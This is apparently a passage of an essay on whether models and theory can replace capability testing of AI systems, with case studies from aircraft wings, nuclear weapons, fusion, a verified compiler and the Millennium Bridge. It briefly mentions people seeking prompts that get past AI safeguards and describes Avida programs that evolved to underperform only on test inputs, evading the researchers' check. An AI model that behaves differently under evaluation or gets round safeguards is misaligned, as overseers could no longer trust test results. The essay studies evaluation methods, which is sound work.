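Herbert Simon himself replied that people are "seldom interested in explaining or predicting phenomena in all their particularity". They usually care about a few abstract properties, which they can often predict without knowing the details. Chemists knew a great deal about matter before anyone had a theory of atoms. John von Neumann worked out how to build reliable computers from unreliable parts, knowing only how often each part fails and how the parts connect.

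Nobody can predict any single flip in a series of 10,000 coin flips, but the number of heads has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50, so the share of heads will be within one percentage point of 50% about 95 times in 100. The centre column of Rule 30 looks much the same, with 5,032 black cells among its first 10,000.

Mathematicians can derive the share of heads from the assumptions that the coin is fair and the flips are independent, but nobody has proved that the share of black cells in Rule 30 approaches a half. Wolfram knows that it stays close to a half only because people have computed a billion cells and counted. Similarly, Bedau explains that observers can measure how often a random Life pattern soon produces a glider, but only by running many patterns. So even a stable average may have to be measured. Measuring it does save work, because a few thousand runs can stand in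 for millions, but it can also mislead. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays the same colour for at least a million.

The average of many chance results is easy to predict only if the results are largely independent. If any two of the 10,000 flips had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the share of heads would rise from half a percentage point to about 16 points.

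A score on a benchmark with thousands of varied questions is a lot like the share of heads in many coin flips, but a narrow skill can be more like a single flip. If the benchmark consists of 10,000 long additions, the results all depend on whether the system has learned to carry digits, so it may get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. The reply from averages applies even less well to dangerous capabilities. A prompt that gets a system to help with a pathogen is just as dangerous if a million other prompts failed, so the risk depends on the setup that gets the most out of the system.

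This also means that Wolfram and the advocates of learning mechanics disagree less than they seem to. Wolfram rules out a general mathematical science of machine learning, while Simon and colleagues think one is emerging, with numerical predictions that experiments could refute. But Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system has "pockets" of reducibility, and he gives the smooth fall in error during training as an example. Both sides therefore expect regularities in the averages. Wolfram doubts that these regularities will reveal much about what people care about, and for narrow skills his doubt is reasonable.

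Herbert Simon's own account of artefacts gives another reason for caution. He argued that people can often predict how a well-designed system will behave from its purpose and surroundings, without knowing how it works inside. This stops working when the task is too demanding, because the system's behaviour then depends on its internal limits. For example, a bridge under normal traffic acts as a level surface, and people learn how strong its material is only when they overload it. Capability evaluations often try to find these limits, since developers want to know the hardest task a system can do.

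## The case from engineering that models reduce testing but do not end it

People who expect predictive models to reduce AI testing without ending it often point to practices like those in aircraft design. Aircraft designers have a far better theory of their products than anyone has of a language model. They know the laws that govern a loaded wing, they choose its shape and materials, and they calculate its strength before anyone builds it, but they still build one and load it until it breaks.

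How much we can conclude from engineering practice depends on why engineers still test. If they test only because their models are inexact, an exact theory of an AI system would make testing it unnecessary. But if they would have to test even with a perfect model of the product, an exact theory of the AI system would not replace testing either.

### Specification, verification and validation

Engineers use verification to check that a product meets its specification, and validation to check that it does what its users need in the conditions of use. Suppose the specification for a payroll program sets overtime pay at time and a half after 40 hours a week. Verification can establish that the program applies this rule correctly. But if the company actually pays overtime by the day, the program is still wrong, and only validation will reveal the error.

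*Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) explains that verification, which uses a mathematical model of a system, can prove a statement about every state the system can reach, such as that none is unsafe. Testing can only refute such a statement, by finding a counterexample.

Confirming a very low failure rate by testing alone can take impractically long. Sifakis gives the example of a system that must fail less than once in 10⁸ hours. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), which drops to 5% when λ*T* is about 3. To be 95% confident that the system meets the requirement, engineers would need about 3 × 10⁸ hours of testing without a failure, or about 34,000 years.

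But a proof covers only what the specification and the mathematical model include. A product with a flawless proof can still fail if the specification leaves out something users need, or if the mathematical model leaves out something that matters in the world.

Predictors of an AI system's capabilities need both verification and validation, as engineering simulations do. *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), draft guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), distinguishes the two for simulations of aircraft structures. Engineers verify a simulation by confirming that the computer solves its equations accurately, and validate it by determining how well it represents the real world for its intended use. They may also calibrate it by adjusting its parameters until its results agree better with experiments. A close match to those experiments is then little evidence by itself that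 the simulation is accurate, because engineers chose the parameters to produce that match.

### What specifies a trained system

The weights specify exactly what a trained system is made of, so a computer can easily verify a copy by comparing the two files. But the weights don't specify what the system is supposed to do.

Developers rely largely on examples for that, and examples leave many cases open. If a system learns that 2 and 2 make 4 and that 0 and 0 make 0, it may have learned to add or to multiply. More examples rule out more wrong answers, but no finite number covers every input the system will receive.

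Some developers also publish documents about how they want their systems to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes guidance on whose instructions a system should follow when those of OpenAI, a business and a user conflict. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude systems describes the values and character the company hopes to give them. An evaluator can check a system's behavior against these documents, for example by giving it conflicting instructions and seeing which it follows.

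Neither document specifies what the system can do. A system that always refuses to help with chemical weapons complies with a rule against helping, whether it could design such a weapon or knows no chemistry. So developers have no statement of the system's capabilities to verify it against.

Sifakis went further and argued that rigorous testing of language systems is almost impossible, because nobody can state precisely how a response should relate to a prompt. That is true of requests for comfort or legal advice, but not of requests for a mathematical proof that a computer can check or a program that must pass a fixed set of tests. Sifakis also held that evaluators could only test neural networks from the outside, although Katz and colleagues had already proved properties of their collision-avoidance networks. Those proofs were possible because they had an exact specification, written as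 inequalities. People can specify many single tasks this precisely, but nobody has done so for a general-purpose system as a whole.

### Breaking a wing

Aircraft makers have specifications, including one for strength. Each part of the structure must carry its limit load, the greatest load it is likely to bear in service, without harmful permanent bending. It must also carry its ultimate load, usually 1.5 times the limit load, without failing.

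Much of the evidence that an aircraft's structure will withstand the required loads already comes from models. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Proof of Structure* (2014) accepts that testing alone is impractical in most cases, because manufacturers must cover every critical combination of loads. But the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) lets them rely on calculation only for the kinds of structure on which experience has shown the method to be reliable.

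The amount of testing therefore depends on how new the design is. A new kind of structure normally needs tests up to the limit and ultimate loads. A structure that resembles a tested one may need only a few extra tests. If it is nearly identical, the old tests may be enough, as when a manufacturer makes an aircraft heavier and thickens some parts to match. For complex structures, engineers use finite element models, which divide the structure into many small pieces and calculate the forces between them. The FAA considers these models reliable only after full-scale tests have validated them.

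Testing the Airbus A380's wing revealed a small shortfall in strength that a good model had not predicted. Airbus had trimmed the wing's weight until, in the model, it had no spare strength at 1.5 times the limit load. In February 2006 the test wing broke at between 1.45 and 1.5 times the limit load, according to FlightGlobal's *Airbus A380 test wing breaks just below ultimate load target*. Alain Garcia, Airbus's head of engineering, said this was within 3% of the target and called it a sign of the model's accuracy.

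Garcia was right about the accuracy, but the wing still broke below the required load because the designers had left no room for even a small error. A forecast that is excellent by ordinary standards can still be too imprecise for a decision that depends on a difference of 3%.

Garcia also expected production aircraft to need essentially no modifications. The journalist Max Kingsley-Jones later reported that Airbus was reinforcing wings on the production line and redesigning components for the longer term. To avoid breaking many more wings, the company planned to recalibrate its model with the test result, use the model to show that the production wings were strong enough, and extrapolate from the results to new versions over the next 40 to 50 years.

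Some problems with the Airbus A380 came to light only after regulators had certified the design, with all its models and tests. In December 2011, people repairing a Qantas A380 after an engine explosion found cracks in its wings, and inspectors found more on other aircraft. The Conversation's *The Airbus A380 wing cracks* reports that EASA then ordered visual inspections of 20 early aircraft.

Aircraft manufacturers would like to replace many flight tests with simulations, an approach called "certification by analysis". Keith Button described a campaign for it in the magazine *Aerospace America* around 2022. At the time, regulators accepted it mainly for minor changes to certified aircraft, such as a new antenna. Rob Gregg, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist for commercial aircraft, hoped it would eventually replace flight tests for half of the conditions that pilots then flew.

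The Gulfstream crash shows why people want to simulate dangerous flight tests. During a take-off test with one engine idling, the aircraft stalled just above the runway and all four people on board died. US investigators concluded that a simulation could have revealed beforehand that the planned take-off speed was too low. But simulations are least reliable near a stall, which is one of the conditions where flight tests are most dangerous. Two common methods for predicting minimum take-off speed differ by 10 to 15% in the maximum lift they calculate, and the more accurate one needs far more computing.

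### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the last in September 1992, according to *Experts* (Losey, 2025). It has maintained its weapons without explosive tests since then, which looks like the best example of models replacing testing. President Trump called for new tests in October 2025, but the energy secretary said days later that the tests being discussed would not involve nuclear explosions.

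Before 1992, scientists designed a weapon, exploded it, learned from the result and started again. Afterwards, they divided a weapon's operation into steps, studied each step with models and experiments (Department of Energy, 2017), and then combined the steps in large simulation programs. Officials assess the weapons' safety and effectiveness every year and report to the president.

The scientists still run many experiments. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024), from the agency that maintains the weapons, reports 193 shots at JASPER, a facility where researchers measure how plutonium responds to shock. The agency is also building Scorpius, a machine to X-ray subcritical experiments, in which plutonium never reaches a self-sustaining chain reaction. Among other things, the agency wants to learn how much ageing plutonium affects the weapons' performance.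 The original explosive tests could not show this, because nobody then had plutonium as old as the stockpile's will be.

Weapons designers also use the codes on designs close to those already tested. The W93, a warhead now in development, uses nuclear components based on deployed or previously tested designs, and the Department of Energy (2023) says that certifying it will require no further nuclear tests. The Department of Energy (2024) also defines a warhead acquisition programme as one that is based on tested designs and needs no new nuclear tests.

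Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group critical of the programme, warns in *The W93 Warhead and Other Future New-Design Nuclear Weapons* (2022) that future plutonium cores will probably differ a lot from tested ones, which could reduce confidence in the weapons or even lead the country to resume testing. But a Los Alamos official told the Exchange Monitor (2024) that Scorpius would help designers work out how light they could make a new weapon and still be almost certain that it would explode only when required. Like Airbus, weapon designers need a better model mainly when they want to reduce their margin.

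Nuclear weapons are weaker evidence for models than they seem. A political decision ended the test explosions, and nobody had shown beforehand that models could replace them. Nobody has compared the codes with a full nuclear explosion since 1992, so the long record without tests shows how confident the experts are but can't show that they are right.

### A wrong forecast and a better one

Fusion research allows a comparison between computer simulations and a full-scale result. At the National Ignition Facility in California, 192 laser beams heat a small cylinder, and the resulting X-rays crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel inside it. The aim was ignition, here meaning getting more energy from fusion than the lasers deliver.

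The designers had sophisticated codes, and the laboratory relied on them when it planned to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. It failed because the real capsules imploded less evenly than the simulated ones, and the fuel never reached the necessary pressure. The result depended on small imperfections that the codes did not represent well enough, even though the equations weren't wildly wrong. No earlier shot had come close enough to ignition to reveal the problem.

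Ten more years of shots followed. On 5 December 2022, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and fusion produced 3.15. By then, researchers had a better predictor, which Spears and colleagues (2025) describe in *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning*. They used earlier experiments to estimate how real implosions differ from simulated ones, then applied those differences to the new design. Before the shot, they put the chance of ignition above 70%.

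The second predictor succeeded largely because of the shots that had proved the first one wrong. But a single result is limited evidence for a probability, since a forecast of 50% would have looked almost as good. The NNSA reports that the facility has since repeated and exceeded that result.

### A compiler with a proof

Defenders of a complete theory can reply that a better comparison for an AI system is a program that has been proved to work, rather than wings or plutonium, because an AI developer knows every weight, while engineers never know every flaw in a piece of metal.

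CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a processor. Unlike ordinary compilers, it has a computer-checked proof that its core preserves the meaning of whatever it translates.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their program, Csmith, generated random valid C programs. The researchers translated each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the answers. If two answers differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake, so they did not need to know the right answer beforehand. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs and found that every compiler silently produced wrong instructions for some valid programs.

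CompCert also produced wrong instructions, but these came from an early stage, not covered by the proof, that simplifies the C code. Another bug came from CompCert's description of the processor. One instruction holds a 16-bit number, which must be between −32,768 and 32,767. The description left out this limit, so CompCert produced an instruction with −44,432, which the next program in the chain rejected.

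The proof still did nearly everything that advocates of a complete theory could ask for the part of the compiler it covered. The researchers found errors in the middle stages of all the other compilers they tested, but none in CompCert's. They also spent about six years of processor time looking for cases where the version then in development produced wrong instructions, and found none.

Testing was still needed at the boundary of the proof, where CompCert took in C programs and passed its instructions to a real machine. Better mathematics could extend the proof, and people could prove the early stage correct too. But at some point the proof has to rely on a description of a processor that somebody else made, and only testing the processor can show whether that description is right.

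### The argument from the environment

Sifakis's notation helps to put this in general terms. He writes a system's behaviour as

*y* = *C*[*S*](*x*)

where *S* is the system, *C* is the context in which people test or use it, *x* is the input and *y* is the result. The system succeeds if *x* and *y* together meet some criterion. A complete theory of *S* tells us how the system responds to whatever reaches it. It tells us nothing about *C*.

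Whether an AI system can book business trips for a company depends on what travellers forget to mention, how airline websites respond and what happens when a payment fails. Nobody can learn these things from the system's weights. People have to observe the travellers and websites, so validation has an empirical part even when the system itself is fully understood. Sifakis makes the related point that ten billion simulated miles don't show that a self-driving car is safe unless someone shows that the simulation adequately represents real roads.

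This is the best argument for the third view, because it holds even if the theory of the system is good. But it proves only that somebody must observe the environment, while its advocates sometimes want to conclude that somebody must run the system there. In principle, the company could record how travellers and websites behave and then derive the system's results from the theory.

Records from before an AI system's release would miss how people respond to it. Travellers ask for different things once they learn what the system is good at, websites block automated visitors, and criminals look for prompts that get around its safeguards. Aircraft engineers don't face this problem with the weather, which behaves more or less the same way with or without the aircraft. An older AI system could supply some of the missing evidence, but only to the extent that people treat the new one the same way.

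The argument is also stronger for some capabilities than for others. For long addition, an evaluator can write down the whole context: the prompt, the tools and the rule for marking answers. A good enough theory of the system could then predict the result. This doesn't work for skills that consist of affecting other people or machines, such as persuading voters or running a shop, because whether the system can do the task depends partly on how the world reacts.

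### How far models can go beyond the tests

EASA's guidance distinguishes a model's validation domain, the range of conditions in which tests have confirmed it, from its application domain, the range in which someone wants to use it. Engineers can usually rely on the model if the application domain lies inside the validation domain, but they need new tests if it lies outside. When the two overlap only partly, engineers have to judge whether the new design is similar enough to the old one, which EASA admits can lead to long discussions with the manufacturer.

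Predictions have mostly succeeded inside the validation domain or just beyond it. In 2026, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories used rockets to crash a truck designed to carry nuclear weapons into a barrier, the second and last full-scale crash in the programme. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) reports that they will use the data to simulate many other crashes. Airbus meant to do something similar with its broken wing, and the W93's designers are keeping the design close to warheads that have already been exploded. The 2012 fusion forecast, by contrast, was for a state that no laboratory had produced. The engineers of the early time-sharing computers, whose predictions were poor, had hardly any earlier systems to learn from.

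Engineers kept testing after their theories became good, but they stopped repeating tests on things that closely resembled what they had already tested. Willem Doeland, an EASA specialist, told Button that the need for more tests grows as a design moves away from what the agency knows well. EASA also warns that a series of minor changes can add up, so it isn't enough to check that each version resembles the one before.

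An AI developer could borrow this approach, treating a lightly retrained system like a modified aircraft and a much larger one like a new design, but it would be hard to judge how similar two systems are. Aircraft engineers compare loads, materials and geometry, and they know why each affects strength. Nobody has such a list for AI, so a change that looks small to the developer may have large effects. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed that changing a system's harness but not its weights can greatly change its score. Even repeating a training recipe can yield a system with different abilities.

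### Where the comparison with AI fails

The comparison with engineering makes AI prediction look more promising than it is in one respect. Structural engineers start from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, which hold even for wings that nobody has built yet, so they have a reason to trust a model a little beyond the tests. Many AI predictors are curves fitted to past results, and a curve that fitted ten systems may not fit the eleventh. AI developers know the exact rules by which their systems compute, but they can't yet derive anything like an engineer's formula for stress from those rules.

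Engineers can also limit what they have to predict. Regulators certify an aircraft for certain ranges of speed, altitude and temperature, and trained pilots keep it within them. People use a general-purpose AI system for whatever they like. A developer could restrict the system to a narrow job and validate it for that job, but it would lose much of its value.

Aircraft designers also use a safety margin to make up for what their models miss. They require a wing to carry 1.5 times the greatest expected load, a figure that comes from experience rather than a calculation of probabilities. It is hard to say what the equivalent margin would be for an AI system's skill. AI systems also face people who deliberately search for a prompt that gets past a safeguard, while gusts of wind are not aimed at a wing's weakest point.

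AI developers, however, have less reason than engineers to replace tests with models. Airbus's test produced one result and broke the wing. An AI evaluator can run a copy of the system thousands of times without destroying it, and even an expensive benchmark run costs far less than an airliner. Engineers turned to models largely because their tests were destructive, dangerous or forbidden. None of these reasons applies to most AI skills, so developers may keep testing even when they have predictors as good as an engineer's. Cheap tests also give the people who build predictors far more data than any wing designer had.

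Dangerous capabilities are the exception, because testing them is more like testing nuclear weapons than testing wings. Evaluators should not let someone try to cause an epidemic to find out whether a system can help. They can divide the work into steps and test the harmless ones, much as US weapons scientists did after nuclear explosive testing stopped in 1992. But those scientists could check the computer codes that combined the steps against records of more than a thousand explosions, and evaluators have no comparable record of AI-assisted epidemics.

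## Can a system surprise the people who fully understand it?

Two arguments about whether to test an AI system rest on unreliable assumptions. People who want developers to test it often argue that nothing like it has existed before, but this supports testing only if new things tend to surprise people. People who think a theory could replace the tests reply that the developers built the system and can read every weight, but this justifies skipping the tests only if makers always know what they have made.

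### Novelty and surprise

Novelty is a fact about an artefact. An artefact is new if it did not exist before, and new in a stronger sense if nothing like it did. Surprise also depends on an observer. A property of an artefact surprises someone if it departs from what that person expected. The two can occur together or separately:

| Artefact and property | Is the artefact new? | Is the property surprising? |
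|---|---|---|
| A footbridge of standard design carries the load its engineers calculated | Yes, though others like it exist | No |
| London's Millennium Bridge sways sideways under a crowd (2000) | Yes | Yes, even to its engineers |
| An existing language model solves far more arithmetic problems when told to reason step by step (2022) | No | Yes, to anyone who trusted its earlier scores |
| A pendulum clock runs slow in hot weather | No | No, at least to a clockmaker |

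In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already released. When they asked for direct answers to the word problems in a benchmark called MultiArith, the model got 17.7% right. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, with no change to the model's weights, raised its score to 78.7%. The same addition raised its score on GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems, from 10.4% to 40.7%.

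Testing contributed to this surprise. The 17.7% was a test result, but the testers had tried only a poor setup, so the result encouraged people to expect too little.

### The Millennium Bridge

The Millennium Bridge is an unusually shallow suspension footbridge across the Thames. It opened on 10 June 2000, and up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, according to Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an article by two of the bridge's engineers. When the deck was crowded, it swayed sideways so much that many people had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades. The bridge closed two days later.

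The engineers' technical paper, *The London Millennium Footbridge* by Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), calls the bridge's sideways movement "unexpected". The up-and-down movement was within the limits the designers had predicted.

A walker pushes sideways only about a tenth as hard as downwards (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021, *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*), so designers paid little attention to sideways forces. They assumed that the small pushes of people walking out of step would have a negligible effect.

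After the bridge closed, the engineers had crowds walk across it and measured its movement. They found that the average sideways force from each walker followed a simple rule:

*F* = *K* × *V*

Here *V* is the sideways speed of the bridge and *K* is a constant. On average, people push in the direction the bridge is already moving. This cancels some of the bridge's damping, its tendency to lose energy and come to rest. If the bridge has damping *c* and each walker cancels an amount *k*, *N* walkers leave *c* − *kN*, which falls to zero when *N* reaches *c*/*k*. Any sway dies away if there are fewer walkers than this, but if there are more, it grows until people can no longer walk normally.

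A test with too small a crowd would have missed the problem. Suppose a bridge's critical number is 150 walkers. A trial with 140 would show little movement, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that 160 would be safe. An article by engineers in Ingenia warns that a bridge's good record with smaller crowds is no guide to how it will behave when the crowd reaches the critical size.

The bridge's sway was surprising, but its new design was not the cause. In 1975 somebody filmed the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a conventional road bridge, swaying in the same way under a crowd of demonstrators. Belykh and colleagues list about 30 bridges that have swayed this way, including two from the nineteenth century, the Clifton Suspension Bridge and the Brooklyn Bridge. The footbridge of standard design in the table could also sway if its natural sideways frequency is below about 1.3 cycles per second and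 enough people walk across it.

The engineers first thought the main cause of the sway was people falling into step with the bridge. That would have been a fact about human behaviour, which they could not have derived from any theory of steel and cables. Belykh and colleagues argue that walking in step is a consequence of the sway, and that the sway can start without it. When two people are in mid-stride, one leaning left and the other right, their sideways pushes can cancel out. If the deck then moves left, one person's leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other's tilts further and pushes more. This produces a net push to the left, in the direction the deck is moving.

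In the simulations, this effect did the most to start large swaying, even though it doesn't require anyone to adjust the timing of their steps. If the simulations are right, much of what surprised the engineers followed from things people already knew, and someone could have predicted it in the 1990s from ordinary mechanics and a simple model of walking.

### Measuring surprise

If an observer gives an event probability *p* and the event happens, the usual measure of their surprise is

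−log₂ *p*

in units called bits. Someone who sees a fair coin land heads receives one bit of surprise.

Suppose that, before the Millennium Bridge opened, one engineer put the chance of serious sideways sway at 1 in 1,000 and a colleague put it at 1 in 4. When the bridge swayed, the engineer's surprise would have been −log₂(0.001), or about 10 bits, and the colleague's would have been −log₂(0.25), or 2 bits, although both had assessed the same bridge.

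An engineer could have had good grounds for the higher estimate. Newland (2003), in *Vibration of the London Millennium Bridge*, points out that the effect was already documented but not well known. A 1993 paper had described it on a bridge of similar size.

Surprise can also fade while the system stays the same. A few months before Kojima and colleagues' paper, other researchers had reported large gains from showing language models worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, so people who knew of that work had less reason to be surprised. Today, when many systems reason at length before answering, the same result would surprise hardly anyone. Likewise, abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger systems surprise only people who expected something else.

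The formula works less well when observers never considered the possibility, because they then have no probability to put into it. That may describe most bridge designers in 2000 better than any figure such as 1 in 1,000.

### Lovelace and Turing

The argument about whether machines can surprise their makers is older than electronic computers. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that it had no pretensions "to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

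Turing (1950) replied to two versions of this objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing answered that people can't be certain their own original work is more than the growth of a seed planted in them by teaching. The second is that a machine can never take people by surprise. Turing thought this was plainly false, because machines surprised him "with great frequency".

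Alan Turing said machines often surprised him because he calculated what to expect in a hurry and took risks. He might assume that the voltage at two points in a circuit was the same, forget the assumption, and then find that the machine did something else. He attributed the view that machines cannot surprise us to a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, that people see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they learn it. If that were true, there would be no point in working anything out. Herbert Simon made a similar point about simulations.

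Turing's surprises about the voltages came from careless arithmetic, and a more careful person would have avoided them. But when a long computation has no shortcut, being careful enough to avoid surprise means doing all the machine's work by hand.

Turing's reply shows that machines can surprise people, but not that they originate anything, so it doesn't refute Lovelace's remark. She didn't believe that people always know what a machine's instructions will lead to. In the same notes, she compared several calculations of the Moon's motion. Of about 295 numbers that should have matched, only 101 agreed exactly. She thought calculation errors were the most common cause of such differences, and wanted the engine to do this work because people could not do it reliably.

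Turing also described a small program he had written for the computer at Manchester. Given a sixteen-digit number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs alone to predict the program's answer to a number they had not tried. Someone with the code, however, could predict any answer by working through the instructions, with some effort.

### Surprise and confoundment

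Some philosophers accept that a computation can surprise its maker but think an experiment can do something more important. The historian and philosopher of economics Mary Morgan gives the standard version of this argument in *Experiments versus models* (2005). She says that a mathematical model can surprise the person who built it, while an experiment can also confound them, meaning it can produce a result that their existing theory cannot explain.

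Her example is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin described in 1948. Chamberlin gave each student a card showing the most they could pay as a buyer or the least they could accept as a seller. He took these prices from a standard model of supply and demand, so he could calculate the average price and number of sales that economic theory predicted. When the students bargained with one another, they made more sales than predicted, at a lower average price. Chamberlin began to doubt a basic assumption of his field, that markets at least tend towards the predicted balance.

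The experiment could have this effect because the students were free to behave in ways the theory did not predict. If Chamberlin had instead written equations in which every trader follows the theory, the results might still have surprised him, but he could have traced them to his own assumptions. Morgan adds that an experiment loses its power to confound if its rules control the participants too tightly.

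Other philosophers think she draws the line in the wrong place. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, argues that a researcher can know a model's starting state and all its rules without knowing what states will follow. She gives an example from Avida, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for computer memory. Researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they tested a copy of each new mutant in a separate environment and removed the mutant from the main population if the test showed an improvement. The population kept adapting anyway. Some programs had evolved to perform worse when they received inputs that appeared only in the tests, so the researchers did not remove them.

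The people running Avida could inspect every rule and every mutation, yet they were still wrong about what their test measured. The simulation's rules explain the result, so it need not count as confounding on Morgan's definition. But it was as useful as many experimental surprises because it exposed their mistake.

Parke distinguishes two sources of surprise: unexpected behaviour, as in Avida, and a mechanism that was present all along without the researcher knowing, such as the genes that Barbara McClintock found could change position on a maize chromosome. Parke thinks that simulations can contain hidden mechanisms of a sort, but she grants that physical systems are probably better for finding molecular ones. This narrows the disagreement with Morgan considerably, since nobody could have found McClintock's moving genes in a computer model whose author believed that genes don't move.

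Even a derivation on paper can change what people believe about the world. *The Value of Surprise in Science* (French and Murphy, 2021) discusses Einstein's three-page 1905 paper deriving *E* = *mc*² from the principles of special relativity. The physicist Lise Meitner heard him present the result in 1909 and still remembered it decades later as "overwhelmingly new and surprising". Physicists already suspected some relation between mass and energy in electromagnetism, but Einstein derived it from a new account of space and time.

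The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein dismissed this kind of surprise, holding that anyone who finds the result of a proof surprising has not yet understood the proof. French and Murphy reply that Einstein's derivation was short and apparently simple, so the surprise can't have come from losing track of a long chain of steps. This doesn't quite settle the matter, since Wittgenstein could say that Meitner had yet to understand even a short proof. But his remark is about people who have the proof in front of them. Even a proof that is easy to follow can be very hard to find, and until someone finds it, a person can understand every premise and still expect a different conclusion.

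French and Murphy also show that whether a result confounds people depends on which theory they compare it with. Special relativity explains *E* = *mc*², but the physics most people accepted in 1905 did not. French and Murphy prefer to ask whether a surprise is productive, a term they take from the philosopher Adrian Currie. A productive surprise makes people re-examine their ideas, whether it comes from an experiment, a simulation or a proof.

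Tests of AI systems don't fit neatly on either side of Morgan's distinction. A trained system is a computation, like her mathematical models, and its weights and input together account for everything it does. But her argument depends on the economist knowing what went into the model. AI developers choose the training recipe but not the resulting weights, so running the system can contradict their beliefs about it, much as Chamberlin's students contradicted economic theory. In 2022, anyone who believed that GPT-3 could not solve multi-step arithmetic problems had to give up that belief, although the system's weights had implied the better score from the start.

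### What a complete theory would rule out

A finding can surprise someone who has a theory because the theory is false, because it leaves something out, or because nobody has worked out that it implies the finding. Only the third can happen with a true and complete theory, which can still imply results that nobody has derived. That is why Wolfram had to run his four-colour automaton to find that its centre column stops looking random.

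People who have a true and complete theory of a system can still be surprised by its behaviour unless they also know every consequence of the theory, and nobody understands a large program that well.

Chance adds a little surprise that no theory can remove. If a perfect theory gives an answer a probability of 1 in 100 and the system produces it, the observer receives about 6.6 bits of surprise. This isn't a flaw in the theory as long as such answers appear about as often as it predicts.

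Novelty by itself is therefore a poor reason to test. The unbeatable draughts strategy was new in 2007, but it came with a proof. Aviation regulators ask for more tests of new kinds of structure because they have fewer past results to check the calculations against. Old systems can need testing for the same reason when people start using them in ways nobody has checked, as with GPT-3 and step-by-step instructions.

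Having built a system is an equally poor reason not to test it. Developers who know every weight still need to derive the particular result they care about. If they have reliably derived that the system will get at least 70% of a set of arithmetic problems right, they may not need to run it on those problems. But with only the weights, they are like Lovelace's astronomers, who knew the laws that govern the Moon and still disagreed about most of the numbers.

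Developers could use the measure of surprise to decide which tests to run first. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the surprise they should expect from a test is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability they give to "yes". This comes to 1 bit if they think either answer equally likely, and only about 0.08 bits if they are 99% sure. They would also have to consider the cost of a mistake, since a 1% chance that a system can help to make a pathogen deserves more attention than an even chance that it can write a sonnet.

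But the method depends on the developers' own probability estimates, so it gives low priority to testing anything they are wrongly confident about. By this calculation, testing the Millennium Bridge with a crowd before it opened would have seemed to have little value.

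## Does the way a system was trained determine what it can do?

Before testing a new system, developers base most of their expectations on its training recipe. They know how much computation and text they used and how earlier systems with similar recipes turned out.

A training recipe that specifies the random starting weights, the order of the training text and the exact sequence of calculations can lead to only one set of weights, so in this sense it determines what the system can do. But for a large system, the only known way to get those weights is to do the training. Forecasters therefore use a summary of the recipe, sometimes just the amount of computation. They usually estimate the system's loss from the amount of computation, and then its score on a task from the loss.

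### From computation to loss

Loss is the error that training reduces. For a language system, it is the average surprise, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the system gave to the token that came next. Forecasters want to know the loss on text the system did not see in training.

As developers add computation, loss tends to follow a power law:

*L* = *c* + *a*/*C*ᵏ

Here *C* is the amount of computation and *c* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Forecasters fit *a*, *k* and *c* to the results of small training runs. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) cites values of *k* from 0.07 to 0.35 for tasks in vision, language and audio. Using ten times as much computation removes 15% of the loss above *c* when *k* is 0.07, and 55% when *k* is 0.35.

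Suppose *k* is 0.1, and a small run has a loss of 1.5, of which 0.5 is unavoidable. Ten times the computation reduces the loss to 1.29, a hundred times to 1.13, a thousand times to 1.00 and ten thousand times to 0.90. A developer could do the three smallest runs, fit the curve and predict the loss of the largest run before doing it. If the true value of *k* were 0.09, the largest run's loss would be 0.94, so small errors in the fit matter when the curve is extended far beyond the runs used to fit it.

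According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a curve to systems trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the curve to forecast GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, and the forecast was very accurate.

Nobody has derived the constants in this law for a large language system, though Cagnetta and colleagues derived an exponent for small ones. Simon and colleagues group scaling laws with Kepler's and Boyle's laws, which people found by measurement before they could explain them. Such a law can be very reliable, but its users don't know in advance where it will stop holding.

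Forecasting a large training run from small ones assumes a fixed recipe in which only the scale changes. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements to training that help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. In an invented example, a new architecture makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who tried it only in small runs would hardly notice the benefit, and a forecast based on those runs would underestimate the large one.

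### From loss to a score

A system's loss is only loosely related to what most people want to know, such as whether it can write a working program. One reason is that loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a system can learn a rare skill while its loss barely changes.

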